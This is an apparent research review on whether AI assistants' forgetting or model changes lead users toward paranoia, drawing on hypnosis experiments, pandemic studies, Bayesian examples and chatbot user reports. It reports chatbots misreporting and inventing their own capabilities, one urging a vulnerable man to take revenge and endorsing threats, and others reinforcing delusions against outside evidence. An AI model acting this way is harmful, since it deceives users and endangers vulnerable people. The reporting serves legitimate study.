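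On the two-factor view, a memory failure in the assistant could serve as the first factor for Ruth, the strange experience that needs explaining. A change of model is closer to Capgras, because the assistant keeps its name but loses its familiar manner, although here something really has been replaced. Neither event would supply the second factor, impaired judgement of beliefs. If two-factor theorists are right, a user whose judgement is intact might briefly suspect an intruder but would then drop the idea, however often the assistant forgot.

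## Can an unexplained event make an ordinary person suspicious?

Prediction-error theories mostly concern error signals that arise without a real cause, whereas Ruth's surprise had one. This is the main difficulty in applying those theories to memory loss in AI assistants, because her surprise should fade once she learns the cause. If somebody explains context windows to Ruth, the next lapse will probably annoy her without making her suspicious.

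The theories apply here only if a real surprise with no known cause affects a healthy person much as a false signal affects a patient. It might, since the two may feel alike. In both cases, something has changed and nothing the person knows explains it. Irregular lapses could also keep the surprises coming, because until the person finds the right explanation, the wrong ones will keep failing to predict what the assistant does. If Ruth decides on Tuesday that the assistant has permanently forgotten Daniel, it may ask her on Wednesday how he slept.

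Looking for an explanation is also healthy. *Is it pathological to believe conspiracy theories?* treats even conspiracy beliefs as inferences that people make under uncertainty. But most searches for an explanation don't lead people to conclude that someone is against them. In the relevant experiments, healthy people encountered something they could not explain, and researchers measured whether they became suspicious of the people around them.

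### Deaf without knowing why

Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist who ran the Stanford Prison Experiment, believed an unexplained change could lead an ordinary person toward paranoia. In his *discontinuity theory*, someone who notices that a part of life no longer fits their expectations looks for a cause, to feel rational, and for other people in the same position, to feel normal. Zimbardo thought either search could go wrong.

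Zimbardo's favourite example was a person who is slowly going deaf and doesn't know it. He describes it in *Philip G. Zimbardo* (2018), an oral history that Daniel Hartwig recorded in 2016. The person's friends seem to be whispering, and people whisper when they have a secret. When the person asks why they are whispering, the friends truthfully reply that they aren't, so now they seem to be lying as well. The person then has to work out what the friends are hiding.

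Zimbardo, Susan Andersen and Loren Kabat tested this in *Induced hearing deficit generates experimental paranoia* (1981). They chose 18 mentally healthy, highly hypnotisable male students and gave each a suggestion that would take effect after hypnosis.

| Group | Suggestion | Did they remember that hypnosis was the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained deafness (6 students) | Trouble hearing other people talk | No |
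| Explained deafness (6 students) | Trouble hearing other people talk | Yes |
| Itch (6 students) | An itchy ear | No |

Each student then joined two of the researchers' accomplices for what he believed was a study of teamwork. The word "focus" appeared on a screen and triggered the suggestion. The three worked on puzzles, first separately and then as a team. As Zimbardo recalled it, the accomplices talked and laughed about a silly man they had met at a fraternity party. A student who couldn't hear them saw two strangers laughing, possibly at him. The accomplices asked each student whether he wanted to join their group, and his answer was one of the measures. Each student also filled in psychological questionnaires, including a standard paranoia scale.

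*Philip Zimbardo's Contributions to the Field of Hypnosis* (Moss, 2026) summarises the result: the students with unexplained deafness became more suspicious, hostile and withdrawn. Those who knew that hypnosis had caused their deafness did not, although they had the same trouble hearing and watched the same laughter. The comparison is valuable because the main difference between the groups was whether they had an explanation. The study is the nearest thing to an experiment on the third link in Ruth's chain, where nobody gives her a cause.

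Zimbardo told Hartwig that the affected students' scores matched those of patients with clinical paranoia within half an hour. Even if he remembered the scores correctly, they don't show that the students were clinically paranoid. Paranoia scales typically ask whether other people are talking about you, and a student who has just sat beside two laughing strangers has a decent reason to say yes. The researchers also removed the suggestion and explained everything at the end of the session, so the study could not show whether the suspicion would have lasted.

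### A racing heart

Zimbardo studied the question again with Stephen LaBerge and Lisa Butler in 1993. This time the hypnotic suggestion produced bodily arousal, such as a faster heartbeat, and some participants forgot where it had come from. Moss reports that they had significantly more distress and a stronger cardiovascular response than people who understood the source of their arousal. The result supports the first half of Zimbardo's idea, that a change feels worse without an explanation, but it doesn't show that the distress turns into suspicion.

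Zimbardo described further work in a 2002 lecture to the American Psychological Association, according to *How normal people go mad*, a report of the lecture reposted by a forum user called Magical Realist. The researchers again created unexplained arousal in hypnotised students, then steered them towards different wrong explanations. Students who blamed their surroundings began to behave as if they had phobias, those who blamed their bodies showed signs of hypochondria, and those who blamed other people developed paranoid symptoms.

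A secondhand account of a lecture is weak evidence, but if the result is sound, it changes how we should interpret the deafness study. It would mean that a missing explanation makes a person look for a cause, and that the kind of cause they settle on depends on what is available. In the deafness study, the available cause was two laughing strangers. Ruth is alone with her assistant, so the cause she settles on may depend on whether she last read about software updates or hackers. It also matters that the researchers led the students in the later experiment to a social explanation.

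### How far to trust the hypnosis studies

The deafness study had only six people in each group, so the difference between two averages had to be about 1.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Effects that large are rare in psychology. When only very large differences can reach significance, the significant results tend to be exaggerated, because smaller estimates would not have passed the test. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication in the 45 years since.

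Zimbardo's participants had ordinary mental health but were unusually responsive to hypnosis. He selected them from the students in his psychology classes who scored highest on hypnotisability, then trained them further. He called such people virtuosos and thought they were a small percentage even of those who can be hypnotised. *Suggested deafness during hypnosis and simulation of hypnosis* notes that deafness is considered rather difficult to produce by hypnosis, and that the few published attempts have had unclear results. Some of the 12 "deaf" students may have heard much more than they admitted.

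They may also have been trying to help. In *The Nature of Hypnosis* (1959), the psychiatrist Martin Orne showed how easily people pick up what a hypnotised person is supposed to do. He had psychology students attend a lecture on hypnosis that falsely presented a stiff dominant hand as a normal part of the trance. When they were hypnotised later, several of the students went stiff in their dominant hand. The hypnotist found out whether each student was left- or right-handed only after the test, so that he couldn't hint at the right answer.

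Zimbardo recalled that the suggestion told students that other people would seem to be whispering, and that the students would try to work out what was meant. He insisted that this had no negative implication. But his theory depended on the whispering, and a search for hidden meaning is half of what he wanted to show. Both deafness groups would have had these hints, so hints alone can't explain the difference between them. The hints could still have supplied the theme that the students who had no explanation for their deafness developed. One remedy is to add people who only pretend to be hypnotised and see how much they can guess. Zimbardo had used role-playing controls in a 1969 study of pain, but the deafness study had none.

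A related weakness of questionnaires is that imaginative people may report odd experiences they haven't had. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* describes an experiment by Merckelbach and van de Ven in which people listened to white noise and reported what they heard. A tendency to fantasise predicted reports of hallucinations better than a measured disposition to hallucinate did, and such over-reporting is one possible explanation. It would be a serious concern among extremely hypnotisable people.

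The most awkward objection comes from researchers who favour hypnosis as a method. In *Developing Hypnotic Analogues of Clinical Delusions*, Barnier, Cox and colleagues hypnotised 12 highly responsive students and suggested that they would see either a stranger in a mirror, a window in place of the mirror, or a window with a stranger behind it. Eight failed to recognise their own reflection. One looked over his shoulder for the other man, decided that he knew him from the year below at school, and named him Anthony. Barnier and colleagues argue that hypnosis can produce such delusions because it both changes what people perceive and weakens their checking of what they believe.

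Hypnosis may therefore supply both factors in the two-factor theory, a strange experience and temporarily impaired judgement. If so, Zimbardo's students had both, while Ruth has only the strange experience. Barnier and colleagues also describe a patient, TH, who no longer understood how mirrors work and took his reflection for another man. His case resembles that of a user who doesn't understand how a chatbot's memory works. But other patients lose their understanding of mirrors without forming such a belief, so the misunderstanding alone can't be enough to cause it.

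The 1981 result is still plausible, and the experiment was cleverly designed. It deserves to be repeated with a much larger group of people who have not been hypnotised. Until then, it shows only that an unexplained change can make some healthy people suspicious in a setting arranged for that purpose.

### A year when everything changed

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger but far less controlled test. The Yale group behind the card game of shifting decks had just begun a new version when the virus reached the United States, and they kept collecting data. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* (Suthaharan, Reed and colleagues, 2021), a preprint that preceded the journal article, describes 1,010 online participants. Of these, 605 took part before the first lockdown, during it or as states reopened, and 405 joined a follow-up that autumn. Each period had different participants,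 so the study did not track any individual's paranoia from one period to the next.

In the new version, three classmates replaced the three decks. Players imagined that they were students choosing a partner for a group project. The points and odds worked as they had with the cards. At the end, players said whether they thought any of the partners had deliberately sabotaged them.

Average paranoia scores rose from January 2020 through lockdown and peaked at reopening. Anxiety rose less, and the rise in depression was not statistically significant. In the preprint, 20 of the 130 people (15%) who filled in the paranoia questionnaire before lockdown passed the threshold for clinical concern, compared with 50 of 231 (22%) during lockdown and 70 of 172 (41%) at reopening.

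That last figure may be inflated by careless participants. Suthaharan and colleagues discarded 111 submissions from the reopening period, nearly two in five of all they received, because the written answers were incomplete or nonsensical. During lockdown they discarded 34, or about one in eight. Someone who clicks at random will agree with some paranoid statements and will also abandon winning decks, which is the pattern the researchers were looking for. They removed the obvious cases but may have missed others. In the autumn they recruited only people who had passed quality checks, and 91 of 405 (22%) scored high for paranoia. Paranoia may have subsided by then, or bad data may have contributed to the summer peak. The link between paranoia and switching after a win was still present under the stricter screening.

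Belief in sabotage rose too. On a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", the average answer went from 0.36 before lockdown to 0.46 at reopening. This looks like the step from "this keeps changing" to "somebody is doing this to me", which the card game could not show, except that the instructions had already given players the idea of a saboteur. They said that some classmates were unreliable and that some might deliberately sabotage the work, so players only had to decide whether they had met such a classmate.

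They were also partly right. As in the card game, the odds changed once a player had settled on the best choice, so a good partner turned bad because the player was doing well. A player who felt that something was punishing success had noticed a real feature of the game, though the researchers had built it in without ill will.

*On Paranoia and the Pandemic*, a later paper, reports that some people who had played with cards believed, when asked, that the decks were sabotaging them. The more paranoid they were, the more strongly they believed it. A deck of cards has no motives and, unlike a chatbot, can't hold a conversation, so if people can suspect a deck, they can certainly suspect an assistant. However, the question itself may have given them the idea, and the people most ready to agree were already paranoid.

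*Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks* (Suthaharan and Corlett, 2023) reported a follow-up with 831 players of the card game and 707 players of the partner game. It again found no difference between the two versions in how play related to paranoia. The correlation between paranoia and volatility priors was 0.24, so either one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

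### Why lockdown does not fit

Evidence from lockdown suggests that uncertainty alone does not cause paranoia, even in the people most prone to it. Schools and workplaces shut within days, and nobody knew for how long. Yet the more paranoid players were no more likely than the others to abandon a winning choice during lockdown, although they were more likely to do so before it and again at reopening. Players in states that locked down early and stayed closed for longer were also less inclined to believe in sabotage (a correlation of −0.26).

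The size of the upheaval did not reliably predict how suspicious people were. Suthaharan and colleagues suggest that people at home had fewer encounters to misread. Clear rules may also have made daily life more predictable, even as the news got worse.

In states that required masks in public, paranoia rose at reopening by an estimated 48% relative to states that only recommended them. Paranoia was highest where people usually follow rules but many were ignoring the mask rule. The researchers compared changes in the two groups of states, which can support a causal claim if paranoia would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both. They checked that infections, deaths and unemployment had been similar beforehand, and that protests over police killings didn't explain the difference. But the groups differed in how rural they were and how strict they were about social rules, and the researchers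 had no record of who had caught the virus or lost a relative to it.

People were frightened and uncertain during the pandemic, but they knew that a virus had caused the upheaval. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence about events with no explanation. It suggests that surprises are more likely to make people suspicious when they come from other people who seem to be breaking a rule. A missing name may or may not be that kind of surprise, since Ruth could take it as a fault in a machine or as a betrayal by something that had seemed to care about her brother.

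### When hearing or memory really fails

Doctors had noticed a link between hearing loss and paranoia in older patients, and Zimbardo's experiment was meant to explain it. He concluded that some paranoid people need "a good hearing aid" rather than a therapist. Linszen and colleagues confirmed the link in 2016, when they pooled the available studies and found that hearing impairment raised the odds of delusions by about half.

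The association doesn't show that much. Hearing loss also isolates people, and ageing or illness can damage both hearing and judgement. The pooled studies also linked hearing impairment early in life to later schizophrenia. People who have been hard of hearing since childhood generally know it, so something besides the missing explanation must contribute to the risk.

Dementia provides a closer match to Ruth's evening. A woman puts her purse in a drawer, forgets doing so, and accuses her daughter of taking it when she finds it missing from its usual place. Such beliefs about theft are among the most common delusions in Alzheimer's disease. Her surprise is real, and her reasoning is sensible given what she remembers. She has no memory of moving the purse, so she concludes that someone else did.

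But healthy people mislay things every week and seldom conclude that they have been robbed, because they know they are forgetful and so have an innocent explanation. A person with dementia may have lost that knowledge along with the memory of the drawer, and the disease may have weakened her ability to reject a bad idea. Ruth's own memory is fine, and she can scroll up and prove it, but she may not know that the *assistant* is forgetful.

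### Losing control and losing confidence

Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky made the broader claim in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008) that people who lose control of events start to see patterns that aren't there. In one experiment, some participants tried to work out a rule but got random feedback on their answers, so they could not succeed. They then looked at grainy pictures and saw more objects in the empty ones than other participants did. In another experiment, people who had recalled a time when they lacked control were more likely to suspect a colleague of plotting against them.

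Later studies have given this effect little support, although it would fit Ruth's case well, since she can't control what her assistant retains. In experiments published in 2018, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tried several ways of reducing people's sense of control and did not find that people saw more illusory patterns. A 2020 meta-analysis by Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found little sign that such manipulations increase belief in conspiracies overall. Laboratory tasks may be too mild to imitate a real loss of control, but the evidence is too weak to rely on the effect here.

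Unexplained surprises can also make people doubt themselves. Willis Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz describe how this might happen in *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting* (2025). Gaslighting means leading someone to distrust their own grip on reality. In their account, a trusted partner behaves unexpectedly, then blames the victim's reaction on a bad memory or an unstable mind. Each episode is a prediction error with a false explanation, and the victim learns from it because the explanation comes from somebody close. After enough repetitions, the victim stops relying on their own judgement.

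This is a theory meant to guide research, not a finding. It corrects an assumption in Ruth's chain, which goes straight from "nobody gives her a cause" to "somebody did this". She could instead wonder whether she ever mentioned Daniel, particularly if the assistant assures her that she didn't. "Gaslighting" is the wrong word for this because the assistant intends nothing, but Ruth could learn a similar lesson. She has some protection because the old messages are still on her screen. Someone who talks to an assistant aloud, or who has deleted the chat, has less protection.

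### How much should one lost name change her mind?

The idea running through these cases is that suspicion depends on how likely the event would be if nobody had done anything wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For Ruth, it reads:

P(tampering | loss) = P(loss | tampering) × P(tampering) / P(loss)

The bar means "given", and P(loss) is the total chance of a loss, whether tampering or something innocent is behind it.

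All the numbers here are invented. Before the lapse, Ruth puts the chance that somebody is tampering with her account at 1%. She thinks a tamperer would have a 50% chance of causing a loss like this one. She also thinks that assistants hardly ever forget, so that without tampering the chance of such a loss is 1%. Then:

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.005 / 0.0149 ≈ 34%

One missing name has taken her from near-certainty that all is well to a one-in-three suspicion. She reasoned correctly, but her mistake was to allow only 1% for innocent losses. In his 2002 lecture, Zimbardo quoted Voltaire's definition of madness: "To have erroneous perceptions and to reason correctly from them."

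Now suppose she knows that losses like this happen half the time without any tampering. The loss is then equally likely either way, and it tells her nothing:

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1%

A second user is more suspicious from the start and puts the chance of tampering at 20%. After the same loss, her estimate rises to 93% if she thinks innocent losses are rare, but stays at 20% if she knows they are common. Knowing the true rate stops the loss from adding to her suspicion but doesn't reduce the suspicion she already had.

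A user who wrongly thinks innocent losses are rare will grow more suspicious with each loss, because each one multiplies their estimated odds of tampering by 50 (0.5 divided by 0.01). Ruth starts at odds of 1 to 99, and two losses take her to about 25 to 1, or 96%. This calculation treats the losses as independent, which they often aren't. Once a conversation exceeds the context window, that single cause can produce a lapse every evening, and a user who counts each lapse as separate evidence will become far too confident that someone is tampering.

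Learning how common innocent memory losses are reduces a user's suspicion only if she believes the person who tells her. If Ruth suspects the company itself, and the company tells her that such losses are common, she keeps her own figure of 1% for innocent losses because she thinks the company would lie. She may even treat the reassurance as evidence of guilt. If she thinks a guilty company would certainly offer it and an innocent one would do so only half the time, hearing it doubles her odds that the company is guilty.

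| | Before the loss | After it, with no explanation | After an explanation she believes | After an explanation she takes for a cover story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1% | 34% | 1% | 50% |
| The more suspicious user | 20% | 93% | 20% | 96% |

The same true statement brings Ruth's suspicion back down to 1% or raises it to 50%, depending on whether she trusts its source. Similarly, Zimbardo's deaf man concluded from his friends' honest denial that they were liars.

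Some evidence suggests that paranoid people make less use of information about intent. *Tracking and changing beliefs during social interaction* describes an experiment by Seow and Gillan in which healthy people received advice that was sometimes wrong. Participants low in paranoia relied less on advice when they learned that the bad advice was intentional. Those high in paranoia gave advice about the same weight whether or not the researchers presented the errors as deliberate. If the same holds for AI assistants, telling a very suspicious user that a lapse was an accident may change little, even when she has no particular reason to think the explanation is a lie.

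## What do users conclude when their assistant forgets or changes?

The experiments on unexplained events used hypnosis, card games and imaginary classmates. The most direct evidence on forgetful chatbots is a master's thesis from Leiden University, *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026). Danisan interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Each interview took about an hour and covered what the chatbot had forgotten, how the user felt and what they did next.

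Eleven of the 12 participants described at least one memory failure. That doesn't show how common such failures are, because Danisan had asked for people who had experienced one. Ten said they were annoyed or frustrated. Six reacted more strongly when the chatbot forgot something personal, and said they felt hurt, disappointed or sad. One compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday. Another had spent at least 30 hours talking to one character and was relying on it heavily when it forgot. The twelfth participant felt slight disappointment for "maybe a millisecond".

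Danisan's participants gave mostly technical explanations. One couldn't see how a machine with so much computing power could fail at something as trivial as memory. Another had told ChatGPT about being an introvert, then got advice meant for somebody who loves going out, and took this as a "reality check" about how little it knew. Two participants talked about trust. One was "losing trust" after repeated lapses, and the other had come to "mistrust it a bit more" and shared less after realising that it forgot things. Both seem to have meant that the chatbot was unreliable. Danisan quotes nobody who thought that a person had removed the memory or that the chatbot was only pretending to forget.

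The closest thing to a persecutory worry in the interviews was about the chatbot remembering. One participant wondered whether their information might one day be "used... against you". Another joked about gaslighting the bot by repeating the correct version until it went along with it.

Most of the participants used free versions, which forget quickly. Danisan cites a Reddit user's estimate that free Character.AI had a context window of about 3,000 tokens, enough for seven exchanges of the length assumed for Ruth. People who see that much forgetting learn to expect it, as the distinction between expected and unexpected uncertainty would predict. Seven participants said they had become more aware of the chatbot's limits over time, and one was no longer shocked by lapses that used to be baffling. These users therefore differ from Ruth, whose assistant had been reliable for five weeks.

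The absence of suspicion is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Danisan's interview guide included a question about how people made sense of the failures, with technical limitations and a "reset" as examples, but no question about blame. The sample is also very small. Even if the 11 had been a random sample of users who had experienced a memory failure, finding no suspicion among them would be compatible with a true rate of suspicion as high as 24%, by the usual 95% standard. And, as Danisan acknowledges, people who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience were unlikely to take part.

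The clearest suspicion in the thesis was of Danisan, who looked for participants by sending direct messages from a new account to more than 30 of the most active members of chatbot forums on Reddit. One recipient posted a screenshot, asking if it was a scam and adding "maybe I'm just being paranoid". The post got over 660 upvotes in a day. Danisan's account was too new to reply in the forum, so the original poster and another member had to vouch for the study. The suspicion was reasonable, since strangers do send scams, but the same sort of people who shrugged off a forgetful chatbot were quick to suspect an unexpected message from a person.

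### Grief without suspicion

*She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025), a New York Times article, describes Ayrin, a nursing student identified by her online name, who lost far more than anyone Danisan quotes. She had instructed ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, Leo, and spent more than 20 hours a week with him. Each conversation filled the context window, then around 30,000 words, in about a week. Each new version of Leo kept the broad outline of the relationship but lost the details. Amanda, a blonde character Leo had invented for one of their stories, came back as a brunette. Leo also stopped flirting until Ayrin coaxed him to start again.

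Each time, she cried with friends as if after a breakup and stayed off ChatGPT for a few days before starting again. After about six months, when Hill's article came out in January 2025, she was on version 20.

In the Bayesian example, two losses raised Ruth's suspicion from 1% to 96%. Ayrin went through about 19 losses, and Hill reports no suspicion. The difference is probably that Ayrin knew the cause. When OpenAI introduced a $200 plan, she paid for it, hoping to keep the current Leo for good, and got a couple of extra weeks per version. She also had a husband and close friends, and told Hill that she didn't believe Leo was real. Her case shows that a person can suffer badly from memory failures without blaming anybody, though it doesn't show that most people would.

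The only hint of a hostile motive came from the chatbot. Ayrin had read that OpenAI was worried about users becoming emotionally reliant on its software, and she messaged Leo that she felt called out. Leo replied, with a winking face, that the company might be "jealous of what we've got". She doesn't seem to have taken it seriously.

Forgetting didn't end the relationship either. According to the Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it*, a reprint of the newspaper's follow-up, Ayrin trusted Leo less when he began to agree with everything she said. She had valued him partly because he told her when she was wrong.

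A transcript that the medical publisher JMIR posted with a clinical case shows a harsher version of the same loss. Sofia, a freelance editor, has spent months in a romance with an assistant she named Stevie. After an update, the assistant introduces itself as if to a stranger, says it has no memory of earlier conversations and suggests a mental health professional. Sofia, who hasn't slept, begs it for one detail of the story they wrote together and tells it "youre wearing her face and you dont know me". The transcript may be an illustration rather than a real patient's log, so it is weak evidence. But Sofia only grieves and pleads in it. She doesn't accuse anyone of plotting against her, even though the assistant denies a shared past that she can still scroll back and read.

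### When somebody really did it

Ruth would be wrong to think that someone had deliberately removed Daniel, but users of Replika, an app that sells AI companions, were right to think that someone had changed their companions. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, which makes Replika, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

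*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Luka gave no warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users as unsure why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote that they were "in crisis", and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, Luka let anyone who had joined before February restore their old companion.

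A Harvard Business School working paper cited in *Alignment Is Not Enough* found that mental-health posts on the Replika forum rose fivefold after the change, from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Because this measures posts, the increase could mean that users became more distressed or that already distressed users posted more.

De Freitas and colleagues explain the distress as "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on earlier research into when people see someone as a different person, including studies of families living with neurodegenerative disease. Changes in morality or personality affect this judgment more than memory loss does. If the same is true of chatbots, Ruth should find it easier to forgive an assistant that forgets Daniel's name than one that remembers him but has turned cold.

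The same team also asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only a beloved pet more, although they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed. When Replika actually changed, users felt betrayed by both the companion and the company, according to *AI Gossip* (2025). Betrayal is closer to suspicion than grief is, because it involves blaming someone. In this case the company was responsible for the change, but users had no reliable account of its reasons.

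The withdrawal of GPT-4o, whose warmth had attracted devoted users, followed a similar course on a larger scale. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived, restored it within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other tasks. One user told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "This feels cruel, Sam". Others mourned companions they had named, and one wrote that their companion, Rui, was not Rui without GPT-4o.

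Lai also found that 52% of the 31 posts that complained about losing a choice, using words such as "forced" or "imposed", made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The language of grief and betrayal did not show a similar increase. The comparison is rough because there were so few posts, but it suggests that people who felt coerced responded in a way closer to political protest than to paranoia.

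*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, had similar results. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 46% of the posts that made demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, compared with 42% in which they wanted access to the model. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has not finished checking its accuracy. The study also had no category for beliefs about persecution, so it can't show how many posters held them.

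Some of the posters' suspicions were correct. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI could re-route sensitive conversations mid-chat, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had announced the practice earlier that month, but users who missed the announcement could correctly sense that a different model had started answering. Users who sensed contempt could also point to evidence. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and in November a member of its technical staff, who posts as "roon", wrote of the model "I hope it dies soon". Neither shows that OpenAI withdrew the model to hurt anyone, but anyone trying to persuade these users that the company bore their companion no ill will would have to explain roon's post.

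Users can correctly notice that an assistant has changed but be wrong about what changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) clinically tested this complaint across model generations and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", which is close to Sofia's line about her companion's face. Both sound like the Capgras delusion, but the student was using a horrible image to describe a real substitution, whereas someone with the delusion believes in one that never happened.

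### From loss to accusation

Three posts on OpenAI's forum show how differently people can interpret similar disruptions. A user of ChatGPT's free version wrote *ChatGPT literally lied That’s weird and scary*, someone who had built long intellectual projects with ChatGPT wrote *Open Letter to AI about its recent changes*, and someone who had come to rely on it emotionally wrote *Emotional Harm Through AI*.

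| Post | What the user lost | The explanation they got | What they concluded | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT literally lied That’s weird and scary* | Facts they had entered several times | ChatGPT's answers: nothing had happened, then a glitch, then a downgrade of the free version | OpenAI deceives free users and squeezes them into paying | A changed setting or plan limit, which ChatGPT could only guess at |
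| *Open Letter to AI about its recent changes* | Projects that relied on "tagged memory" | None | OpenAI was careless with its most serious users | ChatGPT had promised a feature that did not exist |
| *Emotional Harm Through AI* | A warm and playful manner | Something vague about safety features erring on the side of caution | The company had in effect abandoned them, perhaps without meaning to | An update, or a switch to a more cautious model |

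The first post most closely matches the middle of Ruth's chain. A memory failure surprised the user, the user asked for a cause, and the answers led them to infer a deliberate lie. Ruth has only one strange event to explain, but this user also had three answers that couldn't all be true, which was worse than getting no answer. They were right that ChatGPT had told them something false. But it was doubtful to treat the last answer as a confession, because assistants often can't see their own settings, and one that changes its answer under questioning may just be giving way to the user.

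Even so, this is a complaint about a business. The user fit OpenAI into a wider pattern of powerful people who deny things until cornered, and wrote that it would eventually "get what it deserves". But they assumed the motive was money and thought all free customers were getting the same treatment.

The open letter's writer blames carelessness, but accepts that OpenAI had good safety reasons for some recent changes and asks what broke, when and why. According to the letter, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to tag and track the projects, and the writer later discovered that it had only simulated doing so. Someone replying in the thread dismissed much of this as "hallucinated AI output" and asked for before-and-after examples. If ChatGPT did invent the feature, there was never any tracking to lose, which must make the apparent loss especially hard for the user to understand.

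The writer's past matters more in the third post. They had been in abusive relationships, and the sudden flatness felt like a partner pulling away. They spent about three days trying to work out what had gone wrong and looking for a human at the company to ask. Yet they acknowledged that OpenAI might have caused the harm unintentionally. Someone who replied used the most suspicious language, wondering what other rugs the "gatekeepers" would pull.

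Complaints like these can be correct for weeks before a company confirms them. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every turn, so Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It had also made two other changes that lowered quality. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline.

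The trade publication LeadDev described a month of frustration and backlash over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic published its explanation later in April, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), summarising it in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". Users who had noticed the forgetting were right, but any who blamed a deliberate policy would have been wrong about the cause. During those weeks, they had little means of telling from the outside whether the forgetting was deliberate.

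### The death of Juliet

Alex Taylor's case is the most serious, and at first sight it appears to show the complete chain. Taylor, 35, lost an AI companion, decided that OpenAI had killed her and came to believe that the company was taunting him. Police shot him dead in 2025 after he charged at them with a knife. Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*, published in Futurism, draws on an account from Taylor's father and on transcripts that Rolling Stone obtained.

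Taylor had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. His father said Taylor had used ChatGPT before without trouble. In 2025 he began using it to help write a dystopian novel, then dropped the book, learned how to get around chatbots' safety limits and tried to build a moral AI of his own. A persona called Juliet emerged in ChatGPT, and he came to regard her as his lover. The affair lasted just under two weeks.

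Then the chatbot, still writing as Juliet, described being murdered by OpenAI. It told Taylor that she was dying and in pain, and that he should take revenge. He searched ChatGPT for traces of her and concluded that OpenAI had killed her for revealing her powers. When he asked for pictures of Juliet, the chatbot produced images of a murdered woman. It also told him he was right to be angry when he threatened Altman and other executives.

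Ruth would have to supply the enemy herself, but the chatbot gave Taylor a death, a killer and a reason for revenge, in the voice of someone he loved and trusted. Al-Sibai's account mentions no ordinary memory failure that came first. Taylor had also stopped taking his psychiatric medication, which could have brought back delusions even without a chatbot. His case is evidence that a chatbot can feed a persecutory belief about its own disappearance, but not that forgetting produces such a belief.

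### Resets as suppression

Taylor's idea that OpenAI had silenced Juliet is one version of a wider belief that a conscious AI is trapped inside the product and the company is suppressing it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best examples, drawn from the conversations of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Nine of the 19 case summaries list AI sentience as a theme, and three list a feeling of being watched.

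One user told the chatbot that they would stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Another believed that the chatbot was being "tormented". Friends and contacts supplied articles and accounts that contradicted this user's beliefs, but the chatbot dismissed this material. It also persuaded the user that discovering something "they" had worked hard to suppress had put the user in danger. As with Taylor, the chatbot contributed to the user's story about an enemy.

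Two other users had routines for dealing with discontinuity. One invented a ritual greeting to check that they were talking to the right chatbot, and later came to believe that they were being watched and that the chatbot was building a special AI system for them. Another asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, and pasted it into one conversation after another. A participant in Danisan's study did nearly the same thing as an ordinary workaround for the context limit, copying out old conversations and summarising them in bullet points. That participant thought they were restoring lost context, while the chatbot was telling the user with the ritual message that they had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

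None of the summaries describes a delusion that began with a memory failure. In several, long conversations about fiction, philosophy or consciousness lead the user to believe in a sentient AI. Someone who already believes this can easily explain a reset as the company silencing the AI again. Forgetting would then strengthen a delusion that had begun for other reasons. This is a plausible guess, but the summaries don't describe what happened after individual resets.

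It is also unclear how widespread the belief is. In Wu's study, 12% of the posts that demanded something raised the rights, welfare or moral status of humans or AI. That category is too broad to measure belief in a trapped mind, and people can argue that AI might deserve moral consideration without thinking that a company is hiding a trapped mind.

The logs also don't show that worrying about forgetting is a warning sign. To help sort the messages, Moore and colleagues wrote examples of what should and should not count as a mystical theme. One example that should not count was an ordinary software question from a user who wanted to leave a thread and come back without the work drifting off into "forgotten memory".

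### How often does hurt turn into delusion?

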